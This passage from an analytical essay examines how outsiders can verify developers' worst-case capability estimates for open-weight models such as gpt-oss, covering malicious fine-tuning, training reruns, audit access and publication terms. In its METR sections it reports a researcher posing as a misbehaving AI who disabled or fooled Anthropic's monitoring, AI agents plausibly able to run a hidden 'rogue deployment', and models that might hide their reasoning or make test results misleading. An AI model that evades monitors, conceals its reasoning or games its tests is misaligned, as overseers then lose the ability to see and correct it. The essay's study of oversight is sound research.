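| A public body pays for a full repeat | Training, tests and scoring | \$2 million | Strategies that the outsiders don't try |
| Outsiders rerun 3 of 50 training segments | The training record | \$120,000 | Whether the training method was any good |

The figure for testing assumes 20 long tasks, ten attempts at each, 100 million tokens per attempt and a price of \$1 per million tokens.

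### Testing the developer's fine-tuned model

SecureBio worked this way on gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues report running four automated tests with SecureBio, covering human pathogens, molecular biology, virology troubleshooting and "World-class Biology". The fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b roughly matched o3 on average and scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

According to the model card, SecureBio's full assessment also included biological design problems, tasks for agents and manual attempts to draw out dangerous answers. OpenAI reports that the fine-tuned model did better than DeepSeek R1-0528 across the full assessment but remained below o3 "in overall reliability and depth". The comparison with DeepSeek was uncertain, partly because of the browsing harness that model used. SecureBio finished before Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, so OpenAI compared the fine-tuned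 model with those two itself.

In OpenAI's internal biology tests, the fine-tuned model trailed o3 almost everywhere. SecureBio's four-test average showed a smaller gap, which was less reassuring for OpenAI, and finding it did not require anyone to repeat the training. But if a bug had weakened the training, SecureBio would have measured the weakened model accurately and had no reason to suspect the bug.

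Access of this kind has continued. In April 2026, SecureBio had a week with two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's filter for biological content switched off. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers both the launch candidate and a "railfree" variant of GPT-5.6 Sol. Switching off a filter reveals a model's existing knowledge, whereas malicious fine-tuning tries to add to it. For an open-weight release, outsiders would therefore still need the fine-tuned version.

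They could also ask to train that version a little further. If another 5% of training, costing about \$100,000, raised the scores noticeably, the developer had stopped too early. Nobody would have to repeat the first \$2 million of work. If the scores did not rise noticeably, a better method might still raise them.

### Experiments that reviewers design

Reviewers don't need their own computers to examine the training stage if the developer runs the experiments they request. According to METR's tally, OpenAI implemented 5 of METR's 7 recommendations about elicitation but only 2 of its 6 for additional tests. The limit of 14 business days may explain part of the difference, since a good new test needs questions, experts to answer them and a scoring scheme.

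Reviewers who request an experiment still rely on the developer to run it and report the result, which is an obvious weakness. If the developer misunderstands the request, or the same bug affects the new run, the reviewers may never know. They can reduce this risk by requesting an experiment whose result they already know. For example, they could supply training material on a harmless skill that fine-tuning reliably teaches, along with a test they have kept private. If the model doesn't improve as expected, something is wrong with the developer's training software.

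The gpt-oss experiment had a partial check of this sort. Wallace and colleagues report that refusals of unsafe prompts fell to near zero and several biology scores rose during training, so the training software clearly had an effect. Neither result shows that the model learned as much as it could have.

### Repeating the work on smaller models

Training a model a tenth the size on the same material costs very roughly a tenth as much. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b alongside the larger model, so outsiders can already practice on a smaller model from the same family.

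A low score on a small model is not reassuring by itself, because larger models tend to have more dangerous knowledge. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* reports that accuracy on questions about hazardous biology rose with size among Llama-3 models of 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Outsiders would therefore need to fine-tune several small models of different sizes and extrapolate the trend.

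Extrapolation makes small errors larger. Suppose outsiders fine-tune models with 1, 3 and 10 billion parameters, and the true scores lie on a straight line when plotted against $x$, the logarithm of model size. If each measured score has a standard error $\sigma$, the standard error of the line at a new size $x$ is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{3}+\frac{(x-\bar{x})^2}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}}$$

With $\sigma$ at 2 points, the prediction for a 100-billion-parameter model has a standard error of about 4.4 points, so the 95% margin is about 9 points either way. A model predicted to score 5 points below a threshold could easily score above it. The real margin is wider, because the line may not stay straight.

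AISI faces a similar problem with token budgets. It is trying to use runs with smaller budgets to forecast what a model would do with a large one, and it lists whether this is possible as an open question.

Models of about the same size can also respond very differently to the same kind of safeguard. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that language models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on text filtered to remove hazardous biology, resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such text. However, none of the defenses in the study withstood attacks that combined fine-tuning with supplying the missing information in the prompt. Evo 2, with 7 billion parameters and similar filtering, recovered part of what it lacked within 50 steps. This difference may not be surprising, since Evo 2 is trained on DNA rather than English text, but it is a good reason to choose a stand-in from the same family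 as the model in question.

### Public computing

A public body could pay for the computing that outsiders lack, and Europe already has a program that might serve as an example. *CT0* describes a cybersecurity model trained on Leonardo, a supercomputer in Italy, with time obtained through a public call for AI projects. A full repeat would be a large but not absurd request, since a million GPU-hours would occupy 1,000 GPUs for about six weeks.

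Outsiders would need computing power and the developer's data and training software to attempt a replication using the same method. Without the data and software, they would have to develop their own approach. Government institutes are the most likely to have the staff for either job.

UK AISI and CAISI's published work on open-weight models has so far concentrated on testing. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared in July, a few days before the Chinese company Moonshot AI planned to publish that model's weights. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, a 32-step test, in one of ten attempts within 100 million tokens. On average it reached step 17, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the institutes ran only a selection of their tests, and they report no fine-tuning. Their scores are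 therefore a lower bound on what someone with the weights could achieve. The institutes could raise that bound by training the published model themselves, without further permission from Moonshot.

### Rerunning parts of a training run

Outsiders who can't afford to repeat a whole training run may be able to repeat parts of it. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia and colleagues proposed a way to do this, mainly so that people could prove they had trained a model themselves. The trainer saves intermediate versions of the weights, along with the data and settings used between them. A verifier loads one saved version, repeats the training up to the next, and compares the result with the record. Different chips round numbers differently, so the verifier has to accept small discrepancies.

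Suppose the \$2 million run has 50 equal segments, each costing \$40,000 to repeat, and the developer has altered 5 of them in the record. If a verifier picks 3 segments at random, at a cost of \$120,000, the chance of hitting at least one altered segment is

$$1-\frac{\binom{45}{3}}{\binom{50}{3}}\approx 0.28$$

| Segments rerun | Cost | Chance of a hit, 1 altered | 5 altered | 15 altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
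| 3 | \$120,000 | 6% | 28% | 67% |
| 10 | \$400,000 | 20% | 69% | 98% |
| 22 | \$880,000 | 44% | 95% | Over 99% |

Even a 28% chance of hitting an altered segment may deter a developer that expects the same check repeatedly. If it altered 5 segments in each of four releases and faced three reruns every time, the chance of at least one rerun hitting an altered segment would be about 73%. As with a sample of rollouts, the verifier must choose which segments to rerun only after the developer has committed to a fixed record.

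The arithmetic is also optimistic in assuming that a rerun always exposes an altered segment. In 2022 Rui Zhang and colleagues produced false records that passed the original check, with much less work than real training requires. In 2023 Fang and colleagues, who included several of the scheme's inventors, found further attacks. They concluded that nobody could design a provably robust version without a better understanding of how neural networks learn.

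Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud took a different approach that year in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. A model does unusually well for a while on examples it has just trained on, so a verifier can test whether each saved version shows this effect on the data that, according to the record, came just before it. They also have the trainer commit in advance to the random seed, the number that determines the order of the data, so that it has less freedom to pick a convenient one. Their checks caught every attack on proof-of-learning known at the time. In 2024 Srivastava, Arora and Boneh dealt with small discrepancies by controlling how the chips round numbers. They got identical results on different types of GPU, though with models far smaller than gpt-oss-120b.

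The gpt-oss biology model browsed the web during reinforcement learning, and web pages change. So a verifier would probably have to accept the saved rollouts as given and check only how the training procedure updated the weights from them.

Even a perfect version of this check would test whether the developer's record is honest, not how well the developer elicited the model's capabilities. If the developer chose poor data, used bad settings or had a bug in its grading code, the verifier would repeat the mistake and get a matching result. A rerun could catch a hardware fault or a mislabeled file, but these are a small part of the execution faults that worry reviewers. A rerun would also miss a second training run that the developer never disclosed.

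Confirming that the training logs describe the real run still helps outsiders judge the elicitation, because they can then rely more on the logs.

### Cheaper experiments for evaluators and attackers

AI coding agents are making at least some of this work cheaper. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, describes a small test with Evo 2. Over a weekend in March 2026, Lukosiute used Claude Code to repeat the experiment that Black's team had published the year before. Lukosiute had worked as an AI engineer but had no experience in biology. The project cost about \$760, including computing and the agent's tokens.

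| | Black and colleagues | Lukosiute with Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Several weeks | One weekend |
| Perplexity on training viruses, before and after | 3.84 to 2.16 | 3.61 to 2.44 |
| Perplexity on held-back viruses, before and after | 3.83 to 3.55 | 3.60 to 3.09 |

The improvement on held-back viruses was again not statistically significant, and the model was still improving when the run ended. The difference in time exaggerates the agent's contribution, because other researchers had meanwhile published training code for Evo 2 that Black's team did not have. Righetti and colleagues acknowledge that a precise estimate would need a comparison with people working without an agent. The repetition was also not fully independent, since Black helped to check it.

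The agent also made a mistake after a restart. It had earlier found and removed a faulty entry in the data, but it had no memory of doing so and left the entry in. Lukosiute did not catch the omission. Such a mistake can ruin a cheap replication, and a developer could reasonably suspect one if an outside team working this way failed to raise a model's score.

Later agents may need less supervision. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol excelled at reproducing published biological AI tools. Agents should save the most staff time in programming, monitoring training runs and analyzing results, which make up much of the work that a small evaluation team lacks the staff to do.

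Attackers can buy the same help from AI agents. Claude Code did not refuse any of Lukosiute's requests. Righetti and colleagues think the fine-tuned Evo 2 adds little danger because better public models exist, but they warn that safeguards may not last if they depend on fine-tuning being difficult. As agents get cheaper, older worst-case estimates could therefore become too low.

Data may remain an obstacle even when agents do the programming. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, cost about \$1 million to train at 2021 prices and might cost \$50,000 on 2026 hardware. The Protein Data Bank, the collection of experimental results it learned from, cost about \$12 billion. If data is the main bottleneck, agents will help an attacker less than the weekend project suggests. Evaluators may have an advantage over attackers, since a developer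 can lend them its expert data and an agent that doesn't refuse, while keeping both from the public.

For a model whose weights are already public, such as gpt-oss-120b, evaluators could repeat a few inexpensive attacks every year as methods improve. If an attack succeeded, it would be too late to withdraw the model, but the result would show how much safety margin OpenAI should leave for its next open release.

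## Access, independence and the right to publish

Anyone can test gpt-oss-120b without asking OpenAI, because its weights are public. Outsiders need an agreement with the company to see the maliciously fine-tuned version, its training data or its rollouts. The terms of that agreement affect how much their report is worth, even if the reviewers are excellent.

### Scope and evidence

OpenAI set the scope of the gpt-oss review and later narrowed it. According to METR, an earlier version of the guidelines also covered ways to reduce the danger, but the final version did not. OpenAI asked METR whether it had clearly stated the reasons for its capability thresholds and properly elicited the supporting evidence, but not whether those reasons were valid. METR also did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights.

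A narrow scope can be reasonable, since specialists give better advice on questions they know well. But a narrow review is misleading when someone uses it to support a broader claim. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call this an "abstraction error", in which the auditors are right about the part they examined but that part is a poor guide to the company's overall risk. They want auditors to be free to widen the scope if they find something important.

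A developer that selects the evidence can mislead reviewers without meaning to, just as it can by choosing which rollouts to share. Reviewers can guard against this much better if they can ask for more evidence and report what they didn't receive. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditing standards already provide.

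### Time and money

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. They argue that evaluators with three weeks or less usually find only obvious problems, because they lack the time to build a new harness or repeat failed tests. A short deadline can therefore make even a strong outside team's failure to find a problem much less reassuring.

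Giving evaluators more time may force the developer to delay the model's release. If the developer keeps changing the model in the meantime, the evaluators may test a version that differs from the final one.

OpenAI offers to compensate all its outside assessors, either with direct payment or with free use of its models, though some decline. It states that no compensation depends on the result. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, but it uses a significant amount of free tokens from them.

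Brundage and colleagues think separating payment from results is necessary but not enough, because auditors may still believe that future work or continued access depends on a favorable report. For METR, access is probably the bigger worry, since it can't study unreleased models without it. Financial auditors often treat a client that provides 10% or 15% of their fees as a threat to their independence. An AI auditor would find it hard to stay below such a limit because there are so few frontier developers, so Brundage and colleagues want the field to soon find other ways to pay auditors.

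### Who approves publication

In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. The testers may publish noncommercial research if it reveals no confidential information and OpenAI has approved it in writing. Confidential information includes the outputs of any model that is not public on the proposed publication date, and anything the testers created or discovered by using it. One excerpt also makes the terms of the agreement confidential.

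An ordinary pre-release model usually becomes public within weeks, but OpenAI never intended to release the maliciously fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss. Under these terms, testers would still need permission to publish results from those versions long after gpt-oss launched. Another excerpt ends most confidentiality obligations after two years, except for trade secrets. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so they may not all apply to the same tester.

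OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Both aims are reasonable, but the excerpts do not limit the grounds on which it may refuse or set a deadline for its answer. Accuracy can also be interpreted broadly. If a reviewer writes that the elicitation was weak, the developer may regard that as a factual error.

METR's statement on gpt-oss went through this kind of approval under a nondisclosure agreement. METR reports that it changed none of its conclusions but made one material edit. It had mentioned differences between the published paper and an earlier draft when discussing its request for clear criteria for High. OpenAI asked METR to remove the reference because OpenAI considers the contents of pre-release drafts confidential.

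This was one edit, and METR disclosed it in a footnote. But it concerned the definition of High, the weakest point in OpenAI's case, and comparing the drafts might have shown whether OpenAI's account of its criteria had changed. Without the footnote, readers wouldn't have known a sentence was missing, and even with it they can't tell how much the sentence mattered.

### When unfavorable reports can disappear

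A developer's right to block publication can also make the reports that do appear weaker evidence when outsiders don't know how many reviews it commissioned. The developer could have commissioned three and published only one that passed. If outsiders know there was exactly one review, a published pass is as strong evidence as it would be without that right, because the power to hide a failure does not make a wrong estimate more likely to pass.

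In the worked example, each check passes a right estimate 90% of the time, so the chance that at least one of $k$ checks passes it is $1-0.1^k$. For a wrong estimate, let $w_i$ be the share of errors of type $i$, and $d_i$ the chance that one check catches them. The chance that at least one check passes the wrong estimate is

$$1-\sum_i w_i d_i^{\,k}$$

With two methodology reviews, this probability is $1-(0.4\times0.6^2+0.3\times0.1^2+0.3\times0.3^2)\approx0.83$, so the likelihood ratio falls from 1.4 to $0.99/0.83\approx1.2$. The table shows the probability that the estimate is right, given a starting probability of 80%.

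| Checks commissioned | Reviews: one pass published, the rest hidden | Reviews: all published, all passed | Independent elicitations: one pass published, the rest hidden | Independent elicitations: all published, all passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 85% | 92% | 92% |
| 2 | 83% | 88% | 89% | 97% |
| 3 | 82% | 89% | 86% | 99% |

Each additional pass makes an estimate more credible if the results of all checks are published. But if the developer can keep results secret, each additional check makes a published pass less credible, because a developer with a wrong estimate has had another chance to get a pass.

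Editing can do similar damage to a single review. Suppose negotiation over the text makes half the unfavorable reviews look favorable. A wrong estimate would then appear to pass 82% of the time instead of 64%. A favorable report would raise the probability that the estimate is right to only 82%.

There is no sign that OpenAI has hidden a review, and it approved a statement in which METR complained about OpenAI's thresholds. Still, developers could remove most of the suspicion of hidden reviews with little effort by announcing each review when it begins, naming the reviewer and the question to be reviewed. If no report followed, readers could treat its absence much as they would a failed review.

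### Thresholds fixed beforehand

Publishing every report does not help much if the developer can change the threshold afterwards, and METR could not check whether OpenAI had preregistered its thresholds. Brundage and colleagues recommend registering the questions, the measurements and the criteria for success.

A developer can commit to its thresholds before the main run without making them public. It could give reviewers a sealed copy of the document that sets them out, or publish a cryptographic hash of that document. A hash is a short code that reveals practically nothing about the text but would no longer match if anyone changed it. It proves only that the document has not changed, so reviewers would still need to read the document to judge whether the thresholds were sensible.

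A fixed threshold could encourage a developer's staff to stop eliciting capabilities once the score gets close to it. Keeping the threshold from reviewers does not reduce this risk, because the staff presumably know the threshold already.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR had better terms when it reviewed a sabotage risk report by Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Sabotage risk is the risk that a model acting on its own contributes to a later catastrophe, so the review did not concern a worst-case capability estimate. It still shows what outsiders can do with more access.

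METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a process that began on August 20 and ended with publication on October 28. Anthropic gave METR its full, unredacted report, an internal team's draft critique of it, sample data from its tests, and the evidence it had used to rule that Claude Opus 4 was below one of Anthropic's capability thresholds. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, including that the model had not tried to make its test results misleading during training.

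On the checklist, METR asked Anthropic about training pressure on the model's written reasoning. This matters because a model that is penalized for bad thoughts may learn not to write them down. Anthropic first answered that there had been a negligible amount. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This looks like an honest mistake, and METR would probably have missed it if it could only read what Anthropic gave it at the start.

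METR also wanted to know whether employees agreed with their employer's answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal messaging system and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By publication, METR had interviewed only one person, who had not seen the answers, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is weak evidence, but the method is promising because a company would find it hard to coordinate false answers among many employees.

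The public version of the report had redactions, and METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked them accurately and had reasonable grounds for them. The only redactions that mattered to METR's conclusions concerned the differences between successive models, including an estimate of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4. METR saw the estimate and some of the method behind it but could not verify it.

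METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it listed nine minor issues and three significant ones, down from 17 and six in an earlier version of its review. One minor issue resembles the problem of under-elicitation. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 often makes clear errors on tasks that require more than tens of minutes of independent work. METR thought it plausible that a very expensive harness, such as one that takes a vote over 1,000 attempts, could make the model reliable on hour-long software tasks. METR noticed this possibility by reading, but it would have had to build the harness to test it.

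Anthropic also had the right to review METR's text before publication. They informally agreed that Anthropic would check for leaks rather than approve conclusions, and Anthropic made no changes. This arrangement is better than OpenAI's published terms, though an informal understanding is easier to abandon than a contract. METR has since reviewed two more Anthropic documents, a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 and a section on automated research in May.

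### Testing inside four companies

In May 2026 METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, which combined confidential information with results from METR's own tests. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and described how they used them. METR ran four of its own benchmarks, two other benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure.

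METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR said this access let it bound the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

Part of the evidence came from a METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort, although monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes. A description of the software probably could not have revealed this.

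METR still relied on the companies for some facts, including their statements that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. Anthropic had to correct itself on a closely related subject in 2025. METR partly made up for relying on these statements by testing how misleading the reasoning could be and how well the models performed without it.

| | gpt-oss review | Anthropic review | Frontier Risk Report |
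|---|---|---|---|
| What METR had | Draft paper, description of the training data, o4-mini transcripts | Unredacted report, internal documents, answers to follow-up questions, one structured interview | Internal models and confidential information at four companies |
| What it could check | Design of the experiment, and later the published paper | The argument, the redactions, some of the evidence | Performance on its own tests, and monitoring at Anthropic |
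| What it took on trust | That the main run went as described, and that thresholds existed | Computing estimates and most checklist answers | Company accounts of training, internal use and some incidents |

The Frontier Risk Report went furthest, but METR was assessing what the companies' agents could and would do inside those companies. The gpt-oss experiment estimated the worst case, meaning what an attacker could train a model to do. Checking that estimate as rigorously would require access to the fine-tuned model or to the tools for making one.

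### Levels of assurance and access

Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work at METR, propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers can tell how much to rely on an audit.

| Level | Length | What auditors do | What they may miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Run their own tests and read selected documents | Capabilities that need sophisticated elicitation | \$300,000 to \$600,000 |
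| 2 | At least months | Also rerun a sample of the developer's tests and interview staff across the company | Hidden training runs and problems outside the sample | \$1 million or more |
| 3 | Years | Examine any system or decision, with full access to the models | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Check hardware and records on the assumption that the company may cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

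They recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026, they judged level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible. They describe METR's Anthropic review as one of the first level 1 audits.

The weakness that Brundage and colleagues list for level 1 is the main way a worst-case estimate goes wrong, so a level 1 audit would add little confidence that nobody could push a model past a threshold. Level 2 includes a partial reproduction of the developer's tests, but none of the levels, as described, requires anyone to repeat the malicious fine-tuning. Brundage and colleagues designed the levels mainly for models whose weights stay private.

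Charnock and colleagues propose three Access Levels, which describe what evaluators receive rather than how sure they can be. At level 1, evaluators can query the model with its safeguards off and read its reasoning. Level 2 lets them fine-tune the model on their own data. Level 3 adds full access to the model's internal workings and to the developer's evaluation reports and transcripts. Charnock and colleagues consider level 2 clearly within reach for frontier companies today.

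Open-weight models do not fit these levels neatly. Everyone has level 3 access to gpt-oss-120b, but outsiders do not have the transcripts from OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning. For such a model, outsiders mostly need information about the developer's experiment.

### The European Code of Practice

Charnock and colleagues designed their levels around the European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI (GPAI), which describes how developers can meet their obligations under the AI Act. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the European Commission was due to begin enforcement on August 2, 2026.

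Developers that sign the code's safety chapter must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risks. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exemptions, one for models comparable to a model already shown to be safe, and one for developers that can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. interface, a European think tank, argues that developers should have to search for four weeks before they can claim the second exemption. Charnock and colleagues report that under the code, evaluators should have at least 20 business days for most tests.

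Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarizes the code's elicitation requirement as using at least state-of-the-art methods that match the abilities of likely attackers, for example by fine-tuning the model. This is close to the idea of a worst-case estimate. But the code requires outsiders only to evaluate the model, not to repeat the developer's experiment. A methodology review alone would probably not meet that requirement, but tests like SecureBio's might.

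The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) also reduces the scope for selective disclosure. A developer that used no outside evaluator must justify this in its report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The office receives the report, usually by the time the model goes on the market, with no redactions except those that national security law requires. The public may see only a summary, and only if one is needed to assess or reduce the risks. So the regulator can tell when an outside check is missing, even if other readers can't.

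Developers must also update the report if new evidence or better evaluation methods seriously undermine its conclusions. For a worst-case estimate, a newly discovered attack might do so.

### What developers report

Most readers have neither a contract with the developer nor a regulator's powers, so they depend on what the developer publishes. STREAM is a checklist of 28 items that developers should report about their chemical and biological tests, including the elicitation methods, the safeguards that were active and the results that would have changed the conclusion. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, a third party can confirm it instead.

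In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM checklist to three reports from spring 2025, which predate it. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable items for ProtocolQA, the test on which OpenAI later based much of its case on gpt-oss. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met no more than 5 of 19 for any test. None of the three reports gave full elicitation details or stated what result would have falsified its conclusions.

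Reed and colleagues also show why such details matter, using a case in which an easier test format hid an improvement in a dangerous skill. OpenAI reported that o1 and o3 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later used a harder version in which the model must find all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

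A separate December 2025 assessment of company safety frameworks gave OpenAI 25% on third-party replication. The score measures the company's written commitments, so it is only indirect evidence about any particular experiment.

### Secrets and hazards

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators with detailed access to a model's outputs could work out parts of its design, and that people who work with several companies may carry know-how from one to another. Transcripts of biology tests can contain hazardous information. Outside evaluations also take staff time just before a launch, when a company has little to spare.

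Other industries have found workable solutions to most of these problems. Evaluators can query or fine-tune a model on the developer's own computers, so the weights never leave. They can read sensitive documents on site, using accounts that expire. Companies negotiating a merger use "clean teams", who see confidential data but take no part in decisions where it would give them an unfair advantage. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. More technical solutions are less mature. Brundage and colleagues mention a trial in which Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute used secure hardware to keep the model and the tests hidden from each other, but it covered only small systems that were not in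 commercial use.

These precautions make showing secrets to reviewers easier to justify than publishing them. Publishing the biology training data for gpt-oss could have helped an attacker, so OpenAI was right to keep it private, and it gave the reviewers a detailed description. It is harder to see the danger in telling them which scores would have counted as High, since they were already bound by a nondisclosure agreement.
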